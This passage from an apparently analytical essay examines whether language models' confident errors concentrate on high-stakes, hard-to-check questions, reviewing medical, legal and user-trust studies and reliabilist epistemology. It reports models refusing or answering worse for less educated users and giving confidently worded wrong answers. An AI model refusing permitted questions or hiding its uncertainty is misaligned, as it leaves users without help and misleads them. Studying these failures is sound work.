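| Already mistaken | A tenant asks how to use a legal right that doesn't exist. | The same question with and without the false belief |
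| No better source | Someone who can't afford a lawyer asks how to respond to a lawsuit. | The same question from people with and without access to an expert |

High stakes and difficulty checking an answer often occur together, but not always. A surgeon who asks about a dose faces high stakes but can check the answer in a reference book.

### What would count as clustering

A model may know less about rare illnesses than about common ones, and so make more errors about them, but it could still warn users by giving those answers lower confidence. Confident errors cluster where users most need reliability only if answers above a given confidence threshold are wrong more often there than elsewhere.

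That share can rise simply because the model is less accurate, or because its confidence gives less warning. The formula for hard and easy questions separates the two causes. With r again as the share of all answers that are right, and a and b as the shares of right and wrong answers above the threshold, it can be rewritten for the answers above the threshold as

odds of being wrong = (1 − r)/r × b/a.

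The ratio b/a measures how well the threshold screens out errors. It is 0 if no wrong answers pass and 1 if wrong answers pass at the same rate as right ones.

In the earlier example, b/a was 0.44 for both easy and hard questions, so lower accuracy alone raised the share of confident answers that were wrong from 5% to 51%. If b/a had also risen to 1 for the hard questions, that share would have been 70%, the same as among all answers to hard questions, and the threshold would not have helped.

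Confident errors are therefore more concentrated where users most need reliability than lower accuracy alone would explain only if b/a is higher there. Few studies report that ratio, but a lower AUROC is a reasonable sign that it is higher, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many of the answers are right.

### Medical questions and the decision to search

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy of searching for documents only when the model's confidence is low. The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three medical sets. MedQA has questions from the US medical licensing exam with four options each, MMLU-Pro has health and biology questions with three to ten, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten.

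In a study by She and colleagues, the model first answered without documents. They measured its confidence as the gap between the token probabilities of its two most likely options. If the gap fell below a threshold, the system retrieved five documents and the model answered again. They also had the model answer every question with documents, which shows how much searching could help.

| | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
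|---|---|---|---|
| Right without documents | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Right with documents | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| Reported change, in points | +2.4 | −1.4 | +11.2 |
| Answers that documents corrected / spoiled | 23 / 17 | 11 / 13 | 66 / 13 |
| Change those counts imply, in points | +1.2 | −0.4 | +10.6 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on the two easier sets, where documents made little difference, but did no better than chance on the specialist questions, where documents helped most. Other signals did no better on a sample of 200 specialist questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.391, and agreement between five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.522. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Zheng and colleagues found a stronger reversal of this kind among the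 most confident names in social-media posts. At best, correcting the scores raised the AUROC on the full specialist set from 0.506 to 0.507.

This evidence of clustering is weaker than it looks. She and colleagues describe confidence with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89 as "well calibrated", although AUROC measures discrimination, not calibration. The AUROC shows that confidence couldn't rank the specialist answers by correctness, but we can't tell whether the model was sure of the wrong ones because the paper doesn't report how high its confidence was. If confidence was low on every specialist question, the model made no confident errors on them, and a system with a sensible threshold would correctly have searched every time.

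Luck also matters when a model scores 14.8% and random guessing would score 10%. A model that could answer about 5% of the questions and guessed on the rest would get that score, and nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No confidence signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a signal that perfectly identified the guesses would have an AUROC of only about 0.68 here, compared with about 0.94 on MedQA by the same reasoning. With only 74 right answers, chance could also move the measured AUROC by about 0.07 in either direction.

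The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The counts of corrected and spoiled answers don't add up to the reported gains, though the specialist gain is large either way. The AUROC of the same signal on specialist questions is 0.506 in one table, 0.45 in another and 0.391 in the 200-question sample. On that sample, searching only when confidence was low gave 17.5% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for always searching. She and colleagues say they kept the best result from a range of thresholds that included always searching, in which case the figure should have been at least 27.0%.

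A second experiment deals with the problem of luck. She and her colleagues asked five much larger models to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. The table shows the share of correct answers without documents, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
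| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

For Qwen, GLM and MiniMax, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on the licensing exam but much less well on specialist questions. This is the study's best evidence that b/a rises with difficulty. Luck can't account for the poor AUROC on specialist questions, because the models were right far more often than guessing would allow.

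DeepSeek and Kimi don't fit the pattern, because their stated confidence was nearly useless on the easy questions too. But DeepSeek made only eight errors on MedQA and Kimi 18, too few to measure this precisely. The MMLU-Pro results are stronger evidence against the claim, because Qwen got 93.5% of those questions right, yet its AUROC was only slightly higher than on the specialist set. Difficulty therefore only partly explains why stated confidence fails.

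It is also debatable whether users need reliability more on specialist questions. All three question sets are medical, and a licensing-exam question about chest pain may matter more than a specialist one about a rare syndrome. The benefit from documents measures how much knowledge the model lacked, but the user may already have that knowledge. A consultant who asks a specialist question can probably judge the answer, while a patient probably can't.

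### Specialist questions and unhedged answers

Sadi and colleagues compared general and specialist questions and judged confidence by tone. Of their 142 questions, 78 were general and 64 specialist. Before scoring the answers, they registered a prediction that every model's error rate would be at least 10 percentage points higher on specialist questions. Across the full and incomplete versions of the questions, the five open models got 57.4% of specialist answers and 34.0% of general answers wrong. The gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points in every model.

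Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, compared with 88.9% of the right ones. Wrong answers were therefore 0.85 times as likely as right ones to be unhedged, so preferring unhedged answers barely helps. The AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, also implies this. If the ratio were the same for general and specialist questions, about 30% of the unhedged general answers would be wrong and about 53% of the unhedged specialist ones. A reader who trusts tone would then meet many more confident errors on specialist subjects, but lower accuracy on those subjects would explain the whole difference. The hedging figures combine both kinds of question, so we can't tell from them whether tone is less informative on specialist subjects.

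The "specialist" label is also loose. Just over half of that set, 34 questions, came from TruthfulQA and invite a popular misconception. Another 28 were about clinical knowledge and two were about law. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes subject matter with the source of the questions. On the full versions, the models got 18.4% wrong on TriviaQA, 45.3% on TruthfulQA and 58.3% on clinical knowledge, so the misleading questions aren't the only reason for the gap. But the highest error rate, 64.4%, was on school geography, which the study counted as general.

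Fourteen questions were faulty because they referred to answer options the models never saw, as in "Which of the following...". Leaving them out changes the error rates to 54.5% for specialist questions and 28.6% for general ones, so the faulty questions didn't create the gap.

### Errors about the law

In law, the stakes are often high and many people have no expert to ask. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four early models questions about thousands of randomly drawn US federal court cases, such as which judge wrote an opinion or whether two cases agreed. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. Errors were most common for district courts, where most federal cases begin, and least common for the Supreme Court. Among Supreme Court cases, the models did much better on the most prominent tenth.

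Dahl and colleagues also compared the models' confidence scores with their accuracy. Every model was overconfident, and calibration was worse for lower courts and for more complex questions. They conclude that the risks are highest for the people who would benefit most from these models, especially those without a lawyer.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the calibration results. If a model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls, its calibration error grows, even if its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. The pattern across courts wasn't perfectly regular either, since among the appeals courts the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. GPT-4 was the most accurate model but was less well calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with an expected calibration error of 0.190 compared with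 0.099 and 0.057.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* later tested much newer models on ten cases that turned on a 2018 change to Indian contract law and 50 on older principles. Meta AI got five of the ten wrong and 14 of the 50. It stated a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on all 19 errors, so the rating screened out none of them. Its confident errors were more common on the amended law, at 50% against 28%, only because it made errors more often there. Ten cases are very few, and the prompt told the models to rule like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their ratings.

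The authority a lawyer needs is often not among the candidates. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models 5,314 passages from court opinions and asked which of several holdings, or legal conclusions, each passage was citing. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none". Six ordinary language models picked a holding for 38% to 86% of those passages.

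The same experiment shows that confidence can be useful in law. Demir also tested four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. Their probability for "none" distinguished passages that contained a correct holding from those that didn't, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89. But Jev, the most cautious of the four, also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that contained it.

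Missing information can make a model's confidence less useful for spotting errors. A contract may give an ordinary word its own definition, and someone who pastes a single clause into a chatbot may leave that definition out. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 artificial questions with this problem. Stated confidence and agreement between ten attempts both had an AUROC of about 0.62. On real contracts, Jev's confidence score did about as well, at 0.636, but it flagged errors well once the researchers supplied the definition. This is closer to clustering in the strict sense than a fall in accuracy is, because the confidence signal gets worse when something is missing that the user doesn't know about.

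### Who is asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) keeps the questions the same and varies the user, unlike the studies above, which vary the question. It puts a short biography before each multiple-choice question. One biography introduces a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another introduces Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes in broken English.

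Claude Opus, a 2024 model, answered 95.6% of science questions correctly when given no user biography. In one experiment, its score fell to 69.3% when the biography described an Iranian user with little education, but only to 94.8% when it described a highly educated one. GPT-4's score in that experiment fell only slightly for the less educated Iranian user, from 96.2% to 95.4%. In another experiment with different biographies, GPT-4's scores for less educated users fell by two to three points.

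Llama 3's mixed results are a reason to interpret these findings cautiously. In the experiment with the Iranian users, it answered 88.7% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 74.3% with a biography of a less educated American, and only 67.4% with one of a highly educated American. Its score did not fall with six other biographies of highly educated people, so a biography's wording seems to matter as well as the education it describes. On TruthfulQA, it did better for the less educated Iranian than with no biography.

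Part of the loss for Claude came from refusals, which are not confident errors. It declined to answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users and 3.6% of the time when given no biography. In some refusals it said the subject seemed outside the user's experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not measure confidence, and they admit that the biographies they generated are caricatures. The study is good evidence that some 2024 models served some users worse, but not that those users received more confident errors.

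Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, sorted legal questions by the kind of person likely to ask them. They tested eight systems that retrieve passages from the EU's data-protection regulation or Luxembourg's civil code, and counted answers with at least one unsupported claim. On the civil code, a keyword search combined with a small Llama model produced such answers to 80.0% of citizens' questions and 26.2% of legal experts' questions. When GPT-5 replaced Llama, the rate was higher for experts' questions (11.7%) than for citizens' (2.9%).

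When Das and colleagues tested eight systems on two bodies of law, citizens' questions had a lower error rate than experts' questions in 12 of 16 comparisons, although the paper concludes that non-experts' questions are particularly hard. Citizens' questions in this test tend to ask for simple facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing. If real citizens also ask simple questions, they may often be asking the kind of question models answer best. But the test questions came from a benchmark, and people in real legal trouble may describe their situation less clearly.

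An analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn for Stanford Law School, quoted in Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves account for most US court cases in which a party filed AI hallucinations, such as fabricated citations. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it.

Litigants without lawyers may rely on AI more and check it less, so their share of the cases with fabricated citations doesn't show that models make more errors for them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The early models fabricated about 25% of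 their citations, the best mid-2024 release 1.23% and GPT-5.1 6.57%. A lawyer would get the same false citation as a layperson from the same prompt, but is better placed to catch it.

### How the choice of questions creates confident errors

Researchers often choose test questions because models get them wrong, which can make a model's confidence look less reliable than it is. Even a well-calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and a tester who keeps only those questions will see it fail every time. Part of TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong, though newer models make only some of the same mistakes.

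Marking errors have a similar effect. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic marking had rejected correct answers, such as "Hazell" when the expected answer was "James Hazell". Fixing such cases raised one model's accuracy by four points and another's by three, and made both look much better calibrated. In the results, a right answer marked wrong looks the same as a confident error. This problem is probably worse in specialist subjects, where fewer people can spot a mistake in the answer key.

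The evidence lacks a sample of real questions that records how much a wrong answer to each would matter. Sadi and colleagues cite a study by Watson and colleagues of 369,837 real queries, which linked missing details and deeply nested sentences to more hallucination, but they don't describe any measure of how much each error mattered. Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong legal citation is than an unnecessary check, and uses ratios of 1, 5 and 10 only as illustrations.

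A better study would have people rate the stakes of real questions before seeing any answers, and ask the users what they already believed and whether they could check the answers. It would grade the answers and compare b/a between the groups. High-stakes questions may be a small part of traffic, so the researchers would have to sample them more heavily to find enough confident errors for the comparison.

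### Which kinds of need the evidence supports

The evidence does not show that confident errors cluster where stakes are high. Medicine is a high-stakes subject, yet in She and colleagues' main experiment, confidence was a good guide to correctness on two of the three medical question sets. It worked less well on the third, where the questions were harder. Someone with an ordinary medical question may therefore get a fairly useful confidence signal, depending on the model.

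There is good evidence that confident errors harm people with no better source, but little evidence that models give these people more of them on the same question. Which product they use may matter more. In the Indian contract-law test, the researchers used Meta AI through WhatsApp because it was the easiest assistant for ordinary people to reach, and it made almost five times as many confident errors as ChatGPT. If people without money or expertise use whatever is free and easy to reach, they could get more confident errors even if each model is equally reliable for everyone.

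Moderate evidence suggests that confident errors cluster where users can't check the answers. Models' confidence was poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on specialist medical questions and when a definition was missing from a contract, and Kale found the same for local questions in Marathi. Most people would struggle to verify such answers, but a specialist or a local resident often could, and none of the experiments measured whether users could check.

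The case that confident errors fall where users most need reliability is strongest for users who are already mistaken. Sathyanathan and colleagues gave models the same false claims in different wordings, and the models challenged fewer of them when the wording presupposed they were true. Because the claims were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference. Legal questions show a similar pattern. Among 142 new questions that a legal expert wrote for Das and colleagues, those with a false premise had a higher error rate than general research questions in 10 of 12 comparisons. Confidence measures may miss these errors because token probability and sampling agreement are both calculated with the user's premise in the prompt. But no experiment has compared b/a for the same question with and without the user's false belief, so the size of the effect on confidence is unknown.

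## The argument against trusting answers by their confidence

People who can't check every answer might accept an answer when the model's confidence passes a threshold and look elsewhere when it doesn't. This policy seems sensible if confident answers are usually right. The argument against it has four premises.

1. Users accept a model's answers because the answers are confident.
2. Accepting an answer for that reason is justified only if confident answers to that kind of question are right often enough, given what an error would cost.
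3. Confident errors concentrate on certain kinds of question, where confident answers are not right often enough.
4. Users can't tell whether they are asking a question of such a kind.

Therefore users are not justified in accepting confident answers to those questions, even if confident answers are reliable on average.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 adds that people do follow the policy, so the conclusion matters in practice. Premise 4 rules out the obvious remedy of relying on confidence for the safe questions and checking the rest.

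### Do people accept answers because they are confident?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and usually an explanation, but no probabilities. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice exam questions, and from a small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

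For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the stated confidence of each answer (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Every question appeared about equally often in each style, so the wording didn't indicate whether the answer was right. People still believed the answers less with each step down from "sure". This is good evidence that a confident tone makes people more likely to believe an answer.

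People were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which ones were right. The AUROC of their ratings was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

The other 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, and their ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. For the trivia, the token probability was that of "true" when the model judged its own answer. The text people read therefore left out much of what the token probabilities could reveal about errors. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, but that may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They picked them from across the range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right, and people used to easier questions could reasonably have expected more.

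Not every experiment finds an effect of expressed certainty. In a study of 606 people, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025), *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, found no significant change in trust when participants saw certainty cues. Trusting a chatbot is not the same as believing one of its answers, so this result may be compatible with experiments that do find an effect.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people choose to answer at all. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and about half had access to the model's advice. In the paid conditions,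 a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10 and declining earned nothing.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI / with AI | Right, without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI advice on request (314 people) | No | 36% / 6% | not reported |
| 1b: recorded wrong advice on request (310) | No | 44% / 3% | not reported |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings (812) | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
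| | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3: payment reminder at every question (843) | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically (853) | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer, yet they gave fewer right answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI declined more often, which may have lowered their average, but not by enough to explain the gap. Even if they had rated every declined question at zero, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

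These results don't quite establish premise 1. Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people could get an AI answer, not how confident the answer sounded, so a hedged answer might have had the same effect. The topic also encouraged deference, since few people remember the colour of a uniform and most had little knowledge to set against the advice. And because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people follow good advice more often than bad.

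Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the advice was right without telling participants. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes three experiments with more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, people accepted right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones about 80% of the time, so they were about 86% as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. As a yes-or-no signal of whether an answer was right, acceptance has an AUROC of about 0.57, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found for people's ratings.

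Style also affects trust in ways that have little to do with certainty. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that confidence is the main reason people accept answers. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people accept most of what a chatbot tells them, and that a confident tone makes them more likely to. Sadi and colleagues found that most answers have no hedge, whether they are right or wrong. A person who accepts nearly everything will therefore end up with much the same beliefs as a person who accepts whatever sounds sure.

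This also limits how much good calibration can protect a reader. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets exactly 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but it words every answer as "The answer is X". Someone who goes by tone will accept all 50, including the 15 that are wrong. A program that reads token probabilities could do better. It would also satisfy premise 1 exactly, because its developer has written the threshold into it.

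### How often an answer has to be right

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, B the benefit of accepting it if it is right, and C the cost of accepting it if it is wrong, both compared with not accepting it. The expected value of accepting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C,

which is above zero exactly when

p > C / (B + C).

In the paid film experiments, a right answer gained as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made sense only with a more than 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, that threshold rises to 90%. Kalai and colleagues do the reverse in their scoring rule. They start with a stated threshold and set the penalty that makes it the right one.

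Suppose a model gives 1,000 confident answers. Of these, 900 are routine, and 98% of those are right. The other 100 are critical, and 70% of those are right. A right answer in either group adds 1 unit of value, a wrong routine answer subtracts 1, and a wrong critical answer subtracts 50.

| | Routine | Critical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right | 882 (98%) | 70 (70%) | 952 (95.2%) |
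| Wrong | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total cost of errors | 18 | 1,500 | 1,518 |
| Accuracy needed to accept | 50% | 98.04% | |
| Net value of accepting them all | +864 | −1,430 | −566 |

The critical questions are a tenth of the total but account for about 99% of the loss. A user who accepts every confident answer is right 95.2% of the time but ends up worse off than one who accepts none.

Someone who knew only the accuracy and the average loss per error would miss this. The average loss per error across the thousand questions is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 units, so 48 errors would lose 283 units and leave an apparent profit of 669. This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on low-stakes and high-stakes questions. Most of them fall on the high-stakes questions, so the true loss is more than five times as large.

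At these stakes, the policy fails on critical questions with or without premise 3. Even if the 48 errors had been spread evenly, 95.2% of the critical answers would have been right, which is below the required 98.04%. Clustering changes the outcome when the stakes are more moderate. If a wrong critical answer does between about 2.3 and 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the required accuracy is between 70% and 95.2%. The model then appears to meet the requirement on average but doesn't meet it on the critical questions.

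The term "high stakes" also needs care, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit from a right one, not on the size of either. If a right critical answer were also worth 50 units, the threshold would fall back to 50%, and accepting the critical answers would yield a net gain of 2,000 units. A parent who asks a chatbot for a baby's paracetamol dose saves a phone call if the answer is right and may harm the child if it is wrong, so the threshold is very high. A tenant who has to reply to an eviction notice today may have as much to gain from a right answer as to lose from a wrong one.

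The alternatives matter too. The formula gives a value of zero to not accepting the answer, but the user may be able to check it. If a check costs k and always gives the right answer, accepting without checking is better only when

p > 1 − k / (B + C).

For a critical question in the example, where checking reduces the payoff by half a unit, that means an accuracy above 99%. At the other extreme, a user has to act, and the only alternative to the model's answer is a guess that is right with probability g. The possible gains and losses are the same either way, so the user should accept the model's answer whenever p is greater than g.

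The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were close to that position. They also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Following the model was unreliable, since it was wrong about half the time, but the participants had no better way to find the right answer.

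The argument so far is about acting on an answer, and believing it may be a different matter. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for that person. Others hold that stakes affect only what one should do with a belief. The four-premise argument doesn't depend on which view is right, because users who act on a chatbot's answer face the consequences whether or not their belief counts as knowledge.

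### Which kind of question counts

Premise 2 refers to "that kind of question", but every question is of many kinds. Reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, faces the same difficulty. Alvin Goldman proposed an influential version of the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that the process behind any belief belongs to many types, some more reliable than others. Someone who recognises a maple tree through a window is using vision, using vision in good light, and identifying a tree by its leaves. Unless the theory specifies which type matters, it doesn't determine whether the belief is justified.

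The paracetamol answer that the parent accepts can be described as a confident answer, a confident medical answer, or a confident answer about children's doses. In the worked case, reliability might be 95.2% under the first description and 70% under a narrower one. The narrowest description covers only this answer to this question, so its reliability is either 0% or 100%. A defender of the policy will prefer the widest class and a critic a narrower one, and both can call their figure "the reliability of the process".

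Goldman later suggested, in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), using the narrowest type of process that plays a causal part in producing the belief. If the parent treats a question about doses exactly like one about films, the subject doesn't affect how the parent forms the belief, and the relevant process is just accepting confident answers. That seems to favour the defender. But the subject does affect what the model writes, and Sanford Goldberg argues in *Relying on Others* (2010) that when people believe what someone tells them, the process includes the speaker's part as well as the hearer's. If the same is true of a chatbot, the relevant figure is closer to 70%.

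In practice, one can avoid much of this dispute by counting losses. The total of −566 in the worked case is the same however one groups the questions, but it depends on how many of them are critical. If critical questions made up less than about 6.3% of the total, the gains on routine questions would outweigh the losses, although accepting each critical answer would still carry an expected loss. A user with few critical questions could therefore truthfully report that trusting confident answers has worked well, even though it is a bad way to decide about doses.

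A user who can tell the groups apart has no reason to average over them. The sensible class to use is the narrowest one that the user can recognise and has some evidence about. This depends on what the user knows, just as justification depends on a person's evidence in Conee and Feldman's own view. Someone who has had hundreds of good answers and has never heard that errors cluster may be justified in accepting a confident answer about a dose, even if the result is bad. They lose that justification once they learn that confident answers are much less accurate on some subjects. On this view, the argument has more force against developers, who can measure accuracy by subject, than against ordinary users, who have only their own experience.

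### Whether users can recognise a risky question

A user might recognise that an error would be serious, or that the model is likely to be wrong. Recognising that an error would be serious is often enough reason to check the answer. Most parents know that the dose of a baby's medicine matters, and they can decide to call a pharmacist without knowing anything about language models.

Users would do much better if they recognised even some of the critical questions. Suppose the user in the worked case spots half of them and looks elsewhere for those answers, with a value of zero. The loss on the remaining critical questions falls to 715, and the total rises from −566 to +149. Spotting about 40% is enough to break even, so the policy as a whole fails in this example only if users are fairly bad at noticing when an answer matters.

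The paid film experiments show that people do respond to costs they know about. In the third, people with access to AI asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of six questions when they were paid for accuracy, and 5.3 when they weren't. Payment also raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no significant sign of this in any experiment.

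But people adjusted far too little. In the paid conditions of that experiment, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, losing about half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question, and would have done better by declining every question. Payments were the same for all six questions each participant saw, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can pick out a question on which a wrong answer would lose them more money than on the others.

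*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is a study of when people check a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants were given six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, particularly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Those who talked to a friendly version of the chatbot agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

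If people check by habit, they will leave many risky answers unchecked and waste time checking many safe ones. Checking didn't always help either. People who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, but people who relied on ordinary web search did not. The web search result may not generalise, because Yazan and colleagues chose each wrong answer from the misleading claims most common in search results. The questions were also all factual trivia, and none mattered more to the participants than the others. People might check more selectively if the stakes varied, as they do between a question about a film and one about a drug.

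It is harder to recognise when the model is likely to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about when to trust what others say. Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer should monitor a speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, often without conscious effort, rather than presume that the speaker is trustworthy. Tyler Burge argues in *Content Preservation* (1993) that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Even under Burge's more generous rule, a user who knows that a model's confident errors cluster on a subject has a reason not to accept its answers on that subject.

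In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues propose that people have mental mechanisms for avoiding misinformation, some of which assess the source and others the content. Both kinds have less information to use when the source is a chatbot. A doctor asked about a lease will probably hesitate or say it isn't a medical matter, while a chatbot writes about leases and doses in the same style. Assessing the content takes background knowledge, and people often ask because they lack it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of problem.

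One experiment on persuasion suggests that judging content is not a dependable defence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people whose model had argued for the theory reported more trust in AI. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. These models were instructed to persuade, so people may be better at resisting an ordinary mistake.

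People can judge answers better when they are prompted to be careful. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine and hallucinated answers, with or without a warning that the text might be inaccurate. The warning lowered belief in the hallucinated answers but not in the genuine ones. If people couldn't tell them apart at all, it should have lowered belief in both. Premise 4 is therefore false if read strictly. A more accurate version is that users can't tell well enough, which fits the AUROC of about 0.6 in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

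People might also learn from experience. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this with witnesses in mock legal cases in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007). Readers initially found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one. But when both turned out to be wrong about a detail, the witness who had been sure of it lost more credibility and could end up less believable than the one who had been unsure. People seem to judge whether a source's confidence matches its accuracy, not only how confident the source is.

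That would be a good defence against an overconfident chatbot if users found out about its errors. Tenney and colleagues told their readers about the mistake, but a user who gets a false answer about a lease may never discover that it is false. Users will mostly discover errors on questions they can check, and if those are the routine ones, what they learn will mislead them about the rest. A user who checks 50 routine answers that are each 98% likely to be right has a 36% chance of finding no errors, and may then trust the model on questions where it is right only 70% of the time. Discovering errors may not be enough. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave's participants became less accurate but more confident when the AI they consulted was wrong, and this continued even after errors.

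Premises 3 and 4 are both doubtful for high-stakes questions, because users can often recognise such questions and the evidence that confident errors cluster on them is weak. Both premises are much more plausible for questions that rest on a false assumption. A tenant who asks how to use a legal right that doesn't exist can't notice that the question is risky, because the tenant believes the right exists. The model is also less likely to correct a false claim when the user takes it for granted. The argument therefore works better against trusting a confident answer on an unfamiliar subject than against trusting one on a subject that is merely important. This doesn't mean that an error in such a case would do serious harm, since many false assumptions are harmless.

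### Whether human experts do better

The argument may prove too much, because it seems to make it unreasonable to accept confident advice from doctors and lawyers as well as from chatbots. Doctors and lawyers also make confident mistakes, and their clients usually can't tell which advice is wrong.

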